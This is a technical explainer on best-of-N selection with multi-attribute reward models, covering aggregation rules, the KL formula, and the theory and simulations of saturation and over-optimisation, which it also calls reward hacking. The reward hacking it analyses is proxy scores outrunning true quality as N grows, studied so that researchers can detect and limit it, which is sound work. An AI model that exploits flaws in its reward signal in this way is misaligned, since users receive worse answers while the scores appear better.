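# Best-of-N selection with multi-objective reward models: saturation and over-optimisation

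## What best-of-N selection with several attributes is

Best-of-N selection (BoN) is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. Language models generate text by random sampling, so responses to the same prompt vary in quality. BoN samples N responses from the language model, called the base model, scores each with a separate reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. The reward model is a network trained to predict a response's quality as a number.

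Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used best-of-N selection in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), with N as large as 2,048, mostly to see how far one can optimise an automatic score before the top-ranked summaries stop being good. It has since become a routine way to use extra computation to improve an answer. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) describes it as widely used and notes that each further response adds less than the one before.

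A single score doesn't show how different qualities of a response were weighed. A response can be helpful in tone but wrong in substance, or correct but far too long. Some reward models, called multi-attribute (or multi-objective) reward models, therefore output a separate score for each attribute, such as correctness or verbosity. BoN still has to return one response, so it uses a formula, the aggregation rule, to combine each candidate's attribute scores into one number. The choice of rule matters more at large N, because selecting from more candidates optimises this number more strongly and so exploits any flaws in the rule more.

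### The procedure and its uses

For a prompt x, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw N responses y₁, …, y_N independently from the base model.
2. Run the reward model on each response to get its attribute scores.
3. Apply the aggregation rule to turn each response's attribute scores into one number, S(x, y).
4. Return the response with the largest S(x, y).

The draws are independent, so a server with spare capacity can produce them in parallel, but they still take roughly N times as much compute as a single answer.

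Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that the average quality of the returned response depends on the scores only through their ranks within a prompt. Multiplying every aggregated score by ten, for example, does not change which response is selected. However, stretching the scale of one attribute before averaging can change it.

BoN also supplies training data. Developers can fine-tune a model on the winning responses, so that a single draw from it comes close to the quality of the best of N, or they can build pairs for preference training. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes two common ways to build these pairs, matching the best candidate with either a random one from the same batch or the worst one. A scoring error at this stage affects the next model's weights, rather than just one answer to a user.

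NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 project is a full case of multi-attribute selection for training. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, took 20,000 prompts, generated 10 responses to each, and scored them with a reward model that has five outputs. They ranked the candidates by a "goodness score":

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The highest-scoring response became the preferred half of a training pair and the lowest-scoring one the rejected half. The two remaining outputs, complexity and verbosity, were given zero weight. The team chose the weights that best separated good from bad responses on a public benchmark. The extra round of training had little effect. The model's score on Arena Hard, a test made up largely of coding problems, rose from 41.8 to 42.5, well inside the margin of error, and its score on another test, AlpacaEval, fell from 30.7 to 29.2.

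### Training a reward model on choices or on ratings

Most reward models learn from pairwise choices. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, assumes that the chance of a response winning such a comparison depends only on the difference between the two scores. Write y⁺ for the response people chose, y⁻ for the one they rejected and r for the reward model's score:

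P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training then minimises the average, over all recorded choices, of the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people made. It is 0.69 when the model scores the two responses equally, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two. Training with this penalty produces a single overall preference score for each response. This score differs from the score for any one attribute because people weigh everything at once when they choose between two responses.

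Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the data cannot fix the absolute level of the scores, because the loss contains only a difference between them. Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. A response that scores 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another, as Wang and colleagues point out in the HelpSteer2 paper. This is a problem for a fixed threshold but not for BoN, which compares responses to the same prompt.

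The alternative is regression on ratings. Here people grade each response separately on several attributes, and the reward model learns to reproduce the grades. The annotation guidelines of *HelpSteer* (2023), the predecessor of HelpSteer2, set out five attributes on a five-point scale. Helpfulness is how useful the response is overall. Correctness means that it is factual, free of mistakes and covers everything the instruction required, and coherence that it is consistent and easy to follow. Complexity runs from simple to complex language, and verbosity from direct to wordy. With K attributes, predicted scores R₁, …, R_K and human ratings a₁, …, a_K, the regression loss for one response is

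loss = (R₁ − a₁)² + (R₂ − a₂)² + … + (R_K − a_K)²

that is, the squared gap between prediction and rating, summed over the attributes. Training minimises its average over all rated responses. Scores trained this way have a fixed meaning. On the HelpSteer2 scale, which runs from 0 to 4, a 4 for helpfulness means perfectly helpful and a 3 mostly helpful. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, point out that one can therefore filter responses by an absolute threshold as well as by taking the highest of ten. Bradley–Terry scores permit only relative filtering. One of their own Bradley–Terry models gave scores between −33.5 and 2.65 on a benchmark, and nothing in those numbers tells a user where "acceptable" begins.

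Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, observe that when a dataset keeps only which response won, a pair with ratings of 1 and 5 looks the same as a pair with ratings of 2 and 3. Ratings can also miss preferences. In the HelpSteer2-Preference data, annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the cases where both responses had the same helpfulness rating.

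Bradley–Terry and regression reward models differ little in accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained both kinds on the same prompts and responses and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons between a better and a worse response. The best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch reached 92.7%, a regression model trained on helpfulness alone 93.0%, and a regression model with all five attributes 92.4%. I would not use these figures to predict behaviour at large N, though.

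RewardBench averages over ordinary pairs of responses, while BoN depends on the order of the few highest-scoring candidates. Gui and colleagues say standard reward-model metrics barely cover this top range.

Some of the five attributes also overlap. In the HelpSteer2 ratings, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so for most purposes they can be treated as one attribute. Verbosity is nearly unrelated to helpfulness, with a correlation of 0.06. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was about 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness but only 0.43 for coherence and complexity, so the reward model learns the last two from much noisier labels.

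### Turning several scores into one number

Six aggregation rules cover most of what researchers have tried:

- One attribute: rank the candidates by a single attribute score and ignore the rest. This is a single-attribute selector.
- Plain mean: add up the attribute scores and divide by their number. This is an averaged selector.
- Fixed weights: multiply each score by a constant, the same for every prompt, and add the results.
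- Prompt-dependent weights: do the same, but let a small network set the weights after reading the prompt.
- Minimum: give each response the score of its worst attribute.
- Pass mark: discard every response below a threshold on one attribute, then rank the rest by another score.

HelpSteer2's goodness score uses fixed weights. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a plain mean of attribute scores in one version of their selector and average those scores together with a preference score in another.

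An invented example shows how much the rule can matter. Someone asks how to remove limescale from a kettle, and the base model produces four responses. Response A is friendly and detailed but gets the proportion of vinegar wrong. B is correct and complete but runs to a page and a half. C is middling on every attribute. D is two short sentences and leaves out the rinsing. The reward model scores each attribute from 0 to 4. Brevity is the verbosity score reversed so that higher is better, since averaging makes sense only once the direction of each attribute is settled.

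| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| B | 3.4 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| C | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| D | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 |

The next table applies the rules to these scores. Weights are in the order helpfulness, correctness, brevity.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness alone | 3.90 | 3.40 | 2.80 | 2.60 | A |
| Plain mean | 2.80 | 2.70 | 2.73 | 2.97 | D |
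| Fixed weights (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 2.81 | 3.35 | 2.78 | 2.63 | B |
| Prompt-dependent weights, if the user asked for a quick answer (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 2.68 | 1.98 | 2.68 | 3.34 | D |
| Minimum | 2.00 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 2.40 | C |
| Pass mark (correctness at least 2.5, then helpfulness) | out | 3.40 | 2.80 | out | B |

Each of the four responses wins under some rule. D has the highest plain mean because its very high brevity score makes up for its mediocre correctness. Under the minimum, a high score can't make up for a low one, and B comes last only because of its length. The winner under the pass-mark rule depends on where the mark is set. If it drops from 2.5 to 2.0, A passes despite its wrong proportion of vinegar and wins on helpfulness. If it rises to 3.9, no response passes, so a working system needs a fallback.

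The scale of each attribute acts as a hidden weight. If the reward model had made the same judgements but scored brevity from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 4, the plain mean would have returned B rather than D. The same problem arises when a rule averages a preference score, which has no fixed range, with attribute ratings from 0 to 4. Whichever score varies more across the candidates dominates the ranking.

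### Saturation and over-optimisation

BoN maximises the proxy score, which only approximates the true reward, the actual response quality that the user cares about. As N grows, the average proxy score of the returned response cannot fall, because the maximum of a larger sample is at least as high as that of a smaller one, but the average true reward can. The table below shows two ways the true reward can change as N grows, using invented numbers on an arbitrary scale set to zero for a single response.

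| N | Proxy score | True reward with saturation | True reward with over-optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 0.74 | 0.35 |

Saturation is the flattening of true reward as N grows. Going from 16 to 64 samples quadruples the sampling compute and adds almost no true reward, but it does no harm. Over-optimisation, also known as reward hacking, is a fall in true reward as N grows while the proxy score keeps rising. The remedy is to draw fewer samples or change the score. Over-optimised selection may still beat no selection. In the last column, 64 samples give a worse result than four but a better one than a single draw.

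The proxy column is the same in both cases, so the proxy score alone can't distinguish them. Researchers need an independent measure of true reward and a large enough N, since an experiment that stopped at N = 4 could not distinguish the cases either. They can measure true reward by asking people, by checking answers against known solutions, or by using a gold reward model, a stronger reward model that stands in for human judgement and plays no part in the selection. They also need enough data to separate a real fall from noise. Gui and colleagues count a downturn only when the 95% confidence interval for the drop from the peak to the largest N lies entirely above zero.

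Gains from increasing N flatten somewhat even when measured by the proxy itself. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that the returned response outscores a fresh draw from the base model with probability at most N/(N+1). This bound is 80% at N = 4 and 98.5% at N = 64, so the probability can rise little after the first few dozen samples.

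Early work with human judges found over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarising models against a reward model with increasing strength and asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. These models were trained with reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, but the team also tested BoN. When they selected summaries by ROUGE, an older metric that counts word overlap with a reference text, human approval peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used learned reward models.

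### Measuring selection pressure

N itself is an awkward scale for how strongly selection acts, since going from 1 sample to 4 changes the output far more than going from 61 to 64. The usual measure is the KL divergence between the selected responses and the base model's ordinary output. It is the average, over selected responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection makes that response than the base model does. For BoN the standard formula, with natural logarithms, is

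KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Let u be the share of the base model's responses that score lower than a given response. For ordinary draws, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, u has density N·u^(N−1), which is concentrated near 1. At N = 64, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of the base model's output. The average of log(N·u^(N−1)) under that density is log N − (N − 1)/N.

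For N = 4 the formula gives 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64. For N = 64 it gives 4.16 − 0.98 = 3.17, and for N = 405, 6.00 − 1.00 = 5.01. Once N is large, each doubling of N adds about 0.69 to the KL, so each equal step in KL requires more additional samples than the last. Zhang and colleagues had to go up to N = 405 to cover a KL range from 0 to 5.

Stiennon and colleagues gave the formula as an exact value, and later papers repeated it. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even for large N, selection can at most return the better output every time, which doubles its probability, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69. The formula gives 3.17 at N = 64 and grows without limit as N increases. The calculation above fails here because it treats u as continuous, whereas this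 model keeps drawing the same two outputs.

The error is usually negligible for long responses, but it may not be for one-word answers, where a single response can have a high probability. If no single response has a probability above δ, the gap between the formula and the true value is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. With N = 64 and δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.01. Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also gives the formula as a bound, alongside similar bounds for other measures of divergence.

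The formula depends only on N, not on the reward model. All aggregation rules that give each response a distinct score therefore have the same nominal KL at the same N, regardless of the quality of the responses they select. KL is also not comparable across methods. Stiennon and colleagues found that, at the same average proxy score, BoN and reinforcement learning produced summaries that human judges rated similar in quality, but the reinforcement-learning models had moved further from the base model in KL.

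## Why gains flatten or reverse as N grows: the theory

### What exact scores would give

Gains shrink with N even if the reward model makes no mistakes. Suppose it ranks responses perfectly, and the quality of the base model's responses to a prompt follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected quality of the best of N is then μ + σ·a_N, where a_N is the expected maximum of N independent draws from the standard normal distribution:

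a_N = ∫ z · N φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

Here φ is the normal density and Φ(z) is the chance that one draw falls below z, so Φ(z)^(N−1) is the chance that the other N − 1 draws all do. The integral has no closed form for general N. A University of Washington table lists its values for small samples, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists them up to N = 200. For larger samples, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the integral as (0.2069 log log N + 0.942)⁴.

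| N | Expected best, in standard deviations | √(2 log N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.88 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

Going from 1 sample to 4 adds 1.03 standard deviations, from 4 to 16 adds 0.74, and from 16 to 64 adds 0.58. Going from 100 to 1,000 takes 900 more samples and adds 0.73.

The last column is the usual shorthand for this growth. The best of N draws lies near the level that one draw in N exceeds. The normal tail shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2), and setting that equal to 1/N gives z = √(2 log N). The shorthand is too high at every N above 1 in the table, but it is a true upper bound, and *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) has a short proof. For any δ > 0, e^(δ·max) is at most the sum of e^(δZ) over all N draws, and each term of that sum has mean e^(δ²/2).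 Taking logarithms and applying Jensen's inequality gives

a_N ≤ (log N)/δ + δ/2

The right-hand side is smallest at δ = √(2 log N), where it equals √(2 log N). By this rule, doubling the gain requires raising N to the fourth power.

Real quality also has a ceiling, which the normal distribution lacks. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran about 100 independent copies of an AI agent on each of 12 long tasks and scored every attempt with an automatic checker. Twenty agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement from about 100. On one task, writing fast code for a graphics processor, the agents averaged 7.27 with a standard deviation of 3.27, so the normal model predicts about 15.5 for the best of 100. The actual scores clustered just below 12. On 9 of the 12 tasks, the normal prediction for 100 agents exceeded the best score any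 agent reached.

Such forecasts depend on the upper tail. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) uses the same formula, μ + σ·a_N, but assumes a normal shape only for the upper part of the distribution.

When answers are either right or wrong, the highest accuracy that selection can reach depends on the base model. If the base model answers correctly with probability p, a perfect selector succeeds whenever at least one of the N responses is correct, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 50%, this probability is 94% at N = 4. With p = 1%, it is 47% at N = 64 and 92% at N = 256. With p = 0, it stays at zero because no selection rule can return an answer that the base model never produces.

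Errors in the scores reduce all these gains. In the mildest case, the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed. A response's expected true reward then rises linearly with its score, and the winner's expected true reward is μ + ρσ·a_N, where ρ is the correlation between score and true reward. With ρ = 0.5, the highest-scoring of 100 responses is expected to be 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 if the scores had no error.

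Part of the winning sample's lead in score is luck. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. In this mild case, another sample still always helps on average, so a fall in true reward requires a different kind of error.

### True reward at each score rank

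Whether true reward falls depends on how it varies with a response's rank. As before, let u be the share of the base model's responses to a prompt that score lower than a given response. Let Q(u) be the mean true reward of responses at quantile u. For example, Q(0.99) is the mean true reward of responses that outscore 99% of the base model's responses. Let V_N be the expected true reward of the response that BoN returns.

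Gui and colleagues derive V_N from Q in three steps, building on a framework from Khalaf and colleagues.

1. If no two responses tie, the quantiles of the N responses are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1.
2. A response at quantile u wins if the other N − 1 all fall below it, which has probability u^(N−1).
3. Each of the N responses has the same chance of being the winner, so the contributions add up to N times the average of Q(u)·u^(N−1).

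The result is

V_N = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du

This is an average of Q in which the weight moves towards u = 1 as N grows. With a perfect selector and right-or-wrong answers, Q is 0 below u = 1 − p and 1 above it, and the integral again gives 1 − (1 − p)^N. If Q rises linearly from 0 to 1, V_N is N/(N + 1), which is also the upper limit on how often the winner beats a fresh draw. The gains therefore flatten even when true reward rises steadily all the way up the ranking.

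The formula depends only on the ranks of the scores. Quantiles are also comparable across prompts, unlike the absolute levels of Bradley–Terry scores. Jacobson and colleagues convert each score to its quantile within the prompt, which is the chance of beating a fresh draw from the base model, and can then use the same stopping settings for different tasks. Because quantiles are comparable, one can also average Q over many prompts and put the average into the formula.

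In practice, researchers estimate the curve from a finite pool of K scored responses to a prompt, where the true reward of each is known. The response ranked jth from the bottom is the best of N random picks with probability C(j−1, N−1)/C(K, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A single pool therefore gives the expected result for every N up to K. Wang, Chen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with five runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The expected best is 5.4 for one run, 7.1 for two and 9 for all five.

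### What one more sample adds

The gain from the next sample has a formula of its own:

V_(N+1) − V_N = ∫₀¹ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u)

A new response changes the outcome only if it outscores the current best. True reward then changes by the difference in Q between the old winner's quantile and the new one's. The jump between these quantiles passes a given level u if the old winner lies below u, which has probability u^N, and the new response lies above it, which has probability 1 − u. The integral adds up the rises and falls of Q, weighting each by the probability that the jump passes it.

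The weight u^N(1 − u) peaks at u = N/(N + 1), which is 0.80 for N = 4 and 0.985 for N = 64. So the value of a 65th sample depends mostly on whether Q is rising or falling around the top 1.5% of scores, and very little on how the reward model scores mediocre responses.

Another sample can reduce the expected true reward, V_N, only if Q falls somewhere, because otherwise no term in the integral is negative. As N grows without limit, V_N approaches the value of Q at the top of the ranking.

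A hypothetical reward model illustrates the effect of overrating the highest-scoring responses. Of the responses it scores, 40% of the lowest-scoring half are correct, as are 70% of the next 48%, but only 30% of the overrated top 2% are.

| N | Chance that the winner comes from the top 2% | Correct answers returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54.2% |
| 5 | 10% | 65.2% |
| 16 | 28% | 59.0% |
| 64 | 73% | 41.0% |
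| 256 | 99% | 30.2% |

The best choice is N = 5. At N = 64 the selector does worse than a random pick from the base model, even though most of its ranking is correct.

When Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V_N either does the same or moves in only one direction. Raising N shifts weight from the rising part of Q to the falling part, so once an extra sample stops helping, later ones can't help either. One can therefore stop at the first N where the estimated gain is zero or negative. For a Q with several turning points, Gui and colleagues prove that V_N has no more turning points than Q and may have fewer. This also holds exactly for curves computed from a finite pool, so any dip in a published BoN curve has a matching dip in the true reward by rank.

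Khalaf and colleagues earlier listed four possible shapes for the curve: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and immediate decline. Their theorem that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded, non-negative true reward is too strong. Suppose that in the invented example the top 0.01% of responses are 90% correct. The share of correct answers then rises to 65% at N = 5, falls to 32% at N = 256, and climbs back to about 90% at N = 50,000. The single-turn result requires that Q turn at most once. Averaging over prompts can also break that condition, for instance if easy prompts peak at a small N and hard ones at a much larger N.

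### Three kinds of error tail

So a fall in true reward requires high-scoring responses to be worse, on average, than some that score lower. For right-or-wrong answers, Bayes' rule gives the exact condition. Let p₁(s) be the density of score s among correct responses and p₀(s) its density among wrong ones. Then

odds of being correct at score s = base odds × p₁(s)/p₀(s)

This needs no assumption about how the errors arise. If the ratio grows without limit as s rises, the top-ranked responses are almost all correct. If it approaches 1, they are no better than the base model's average, and if it approaches 0, they are almost all wrong.

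Predicting which of these happens requires a model of the errors. In the simplest model, the score is the true reward plus an independent error, S = R + ε, where R is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. A response with score s is then either correct with an error of s − 1 or wrong with an error of s. The ratio depends on how likely those two errors are relative to each other, so the outcome at large N depends on the error tail, the distribution of rare, very large scoring errors.

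The next table shows the result for a base model that is right half the time. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and tails that shrink exponentially, like e^(−t/b), where b is its scale. Student's t-distribution looks like a normal distribution near the centre, but its tails shrink only as a power of t. The smaller its degrees-of-freedom parameter, the heavier the tails.

| Score s | Normal error, standard deviation 1 | Laplace error, scale 1 | Student-t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
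|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.8% correct | 73.1% correct | 75.4% correct |
| 4 | 97.1% | 73.1% | 71.5% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 73.1% | 62.4% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 73.1% | 56.3% |

With normal errors, an error of 8 is about 1,800 times less likely than an error of 7, so a response that scores 8 is almost certainly correct. With Laplace errors of scale 1, an error of 2 is e ≈ 2.7 times less likely than an error of 1, and the ratio is the same for 16 and 15, so every score above 1 is equally strong evidence that the response is correct. With Student-t errors, an error of 16 is nearly as likely as one of 15, so a very high score mainly indicates a large error.

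Gui and colleagues prove the general version for any true reward with an upper and a lower limit. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of the error density falls, far out in the tail. At the top of the ranking, mean true reward approaches

m(λ) = E[R·e^(λR)] / E[e^(λR)]

where E is an average over the base model's responses. This is the base model's average with better responses weighted more heavily, by the factor e^(λR). There are three cases.

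| Error | λ | True reward as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | infinite | keeps rising towards the best the base model produces |
| Laplace, scale b | 1/b | rises to a plateau between the base average and the best |
| Student-t, Pareto, log-normal | 0 | returns to the base average |

For right-or-wrong answers with base accuracy μ, the Laplace plateau is easy to compute:

log-odds of the plateau = log-odds of μ + 1/b

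When the base accuracy μ is 50%, its log-odds are zero. Accuracy then plateaus at 73.1% if the reward model's error scale is 1 and at 88.1% if it is 0.5, however large N is. A perfect selector would reach 94% with four samples. With an error scale of 1 and a base accuracy of 20%, the plateau is 40.5%. A better base model or a reward model with smaller errors raises the plateau.

BoN reaches the plateau quickly. In the case with 50% accuracy and scale 1, about 34% of responses score above 1, and any response that does has the plateau accuracy. With 16 samples, the chance that none scores above 1 is roughly one in 800, so drawing more samples adds almost nothing to accuracy.

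When errors are normally distributed, the gains never stop, but they become very slow. If true reward is spread evenly over a range, the remaining gap to the best possible value shrinks as σ/√(2 log N), where σ here is the standard deviation of the error. For right-or-wrong answers, the error rate eventually falls more slowly than any negative power of N.

With heavy-tailed errors there is a best N, provided that some N beats a random pick. For right-or-wrong answers with 50% base accuracy and Student-t errors, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and 22 to 24 with five. Tripling the errors barely changes the best N. Accuracy can decline slowly past the peak. With three degrees of freedom, their approximation and its measured accuracy imply that the selector is right about 66% of the time at N = 100, 58% at 1,000 and 54% at 10,000.

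Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, had already proved that a similar split holds when true reward has no upper limit. They model selection as keeping every response above a score threshold and then raise the threshold. If the error is independent of true reward and has a much heavier tail, the average true reward of the kept responses returns to the base average. If the error tail shrinks faster than any exponential, average true reward grows without limit.

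They add that a bounded reward function prevents the failure in reinforcement learning. In BoN, whether bounding helps depends on how the scores are bounded. Squashing the final score into the range 0 to 1 with a sigmoid keeps the order of the responses, so BoN returns the same response and the failure remains. Squashing each attribute score before adding them up can change the order, so BoN may return a different response.

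A broader result from Gui and colleagues covers the whole curve as well as its end. If the logarithm of the error density is concave (it bends downwards or runs straight), Q never falls as N grows, whatever mix of good and bad responses the base model produces. Normal and Laplace errors both qualify. For every independent error without this property, Q falls somewhere on the curve for at least one pair of reward levels.

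### Larger errors on bad responses

Normally distributed errors are safe in these results only because they are equally large for good and bad responses. Suppose instead that the reward model's scores vary more for wrong answers. Correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5. Half of the base model's answers are correct.

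| Score | Correct among responses with this score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 5 | 12% |

This reward model scores the correct answer higher in 71% of random pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. But very high scores come mostly from wrong answers, because a score of 5 is 4 standard deviations above the average for correct answers and only 3.3 above the average for wrong ones. Above a score of about 3.5, which one response in 125 exceeds, most answers are wrong. With a few hundred samples, the selector picks a correct answer less than half the time, and its accuracy tends to zero as N grows further.

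The algebra shows why the higher average score of correct answers doesn't prevent this. For a response with true reward r and error standard deviation σ(r), the logarithm of the normal density at score s is

−s²/(2σ(r)²) + s·r/σ(r)² + terms that do not grow with s

The first term depends on the size of the error and grows with s², so at high scores it dominates the second term, which contains the true reward and grows in proportion to s. The highest-scoring responses then come mainly from the type with the largest σ(r). Gui and colleagues prove that V_N tends to the reward level at which the error is largest, if there is only one such level. If that level is below the base average, selection ends up worse than a random pick. If the errors are largest on the best responses, V_N tends to the maximum.

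The scores in this example have light tails because they are a mixture of two normal distributions. A histogram of the scores would not show whether gains will flatten or reverse. To predict that, one has to know which of the top-scoring responses are actually good.

### Defects that stay hidden until N is large

Suppose two reward models have the same Q except in the top fraction d of scores. Their results at a given N can differ only when the winner comes from that fraction, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − d)^N. If true reward runs from 0 to 1, the difference in V_N is at most this probability, which is itself at most N·d.

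If a reward model has a defect in the top 0.1% of its scores, the defective fraction d is 0.001. Best-of-N then has a 1% chance of selecting a response from the defective region at N = 10, 6% at N = 64 and 63% at N = 1,000, so the defect has little effect until N approaches 1/d. Pairwise benchmarks such as RewardBench also barely detect it.

Rare glitches have the same effect. Suppose a reward model's errors are normally distributed, except that one response in 10,000 gets a heavy-tailed error, perhaps because of odd formatting. At N = 100, only 1% of batches contain such a response, and the BoN curve looks like the safe case of purely normal errors. At N = 10,000, 63% of batches contain one. As N grows further, the glitches account for nearly all the top scores, and if they are unrelated to quality, average true reward returns to that of the base model. Halving the glitch rate roughly doubles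 the N at which glitches start to matter, but doesn't change the eventual outcome.

So no test up to a given N can show that a larger N is safe. Gui and colleagues advise against extrapolating a rising curve to N larger than the pool of responses used to measure it. They suggest examining the tail directly by plotting, for each score s, the logarithm of the share of low-quality responses that score above s. If the errors are independent of quality, a curve that keeps getting steeper suggests the normal case, a straight line suggests a plateau, and a curve that levels off suggests heavy tails. The plot needs labelled responses, and it can miss the same rare defects as the tests, because a pool of 1,000 contains only about one response from the top 0.1%.

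### The synthetic tests

Gui and colleagues checked these predictions on simulated scores with N up to 512. They tested all 162 combinations of three distributions of true reward, six levels of correlation between score and true reward, and nine kinds of error. The errors were normal, Laplace, Student-t with six different values for the degrees of freedom, and one type that multiplies true reward instead of adding to it. For each combination they simulated 20,000 sets of 512 candidates.

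The main comparison used true reward spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, which gives it a standard deviation of 1.

| Error | Result up to N = 512, over six correlations |
|---|---|
| Normal | rising throughout |
| Laplace | no downturn; mostly a plateau |
| Student-t, 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom | downturn at all six |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | borderline |
| Student-t, 30 degrees of freedom | rising throughout |

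The result for 30 degrees of freedom is the most useful for interpreting real curves, because an experiment with a few hundred samples could not distinguish this case from a safe one. The error is heavy-tailed, so in theory true reward must eventually return to the base average. But it returns roughly as N^(−1/30), which is still 0.81 at N = 512. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, the corresponding factor is 0.08.

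A higher correlation between score and true reward delayed the downturn and made it smaller, but did not remove it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the drop between the peak and N = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true reward. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak was at N = 128 and the drop was only 0.02 standard deviations. A more accurate reward model, such as one trained on more preference data, can therefore allow a larger N, but true reward can still fall if N is too large.

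Results were more mixed for the other two distributions of true reward. With right-or-wrong rewards, 28 of the 54 combinations turned down, 19 were flat or inconclusive, and 7 kept rising. With normally distributed true reward, 17 turned down, 6 were flat or inconclusive, and 31 kept rising. Normally distributed reward has no upper limit, so top scores can come from very good responses as well as from very large errors, and the outcome depends on the tails of both the true reward and the error.

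Twelve further simulations used normally distributed errors whose variance differed between responses. When the errors grew with true reward, all six curves were highest at N = 512. When the errors were larger on worse responses, four of the six curves turned down, with peaks at N = 4, 6, 12 and 32. The largest drop was 1.94 standard deviations. Because no response can be more than 1.73 standard deviations above the average, selection in that case ended below a random pick. One of the four reward models whose curves turned down still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. However, the simulated difference in error size was large, with a standard deviation about seven times as great for the worst response as for the best.

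These simulations confirm the mathematics and show how large N must be before each effect appears. They assume the same error models as the theorems, so they can't show which kind of error real reward models make.

### Where the assumptions may fail

Independence between error and true reward is the weakest assumption. Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. For example, a reward model that overrates confident, polished text makes its largest errors on polished wrong answers. In the paper that contains the theory, Gui and colleagues also report tests on real answers, where top-scoring programs were sometimes wrong more often than average. The independent additive errors in the table (normal, Laplace and heavy-tailed) can't produce that result in the far tail, because each leaves the top of the ranking at least as good as the base average.

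There is little direct evidence on error tails. Kwa and colleagues generated 16,000 short responses with a Llama chat model and scored them with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The scores looked approximately normal, but the result was ambiguous when they scored 30,000 random token strings instead. They take light-tailed scores as a strong sign of light-tailed errors. That is reasonable if errors are independent of quality, but scores are also light-tailed in the example with unequal variances, where selection ends in almost certain failure. A sample of 16,000 also contains little information about events rarer than one in 16,000.

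The limits are idealised. A reward model with a maximum input length has finitely many possible inputs, so its errors are bounded, and "heavy-tailed" can only describe those errors over the range that occurs. The formula for V_N also assumes a continuous score, whereas real scores contain ties. The finite-pool calculation handles ties by averaging the true reward of the tied responses.

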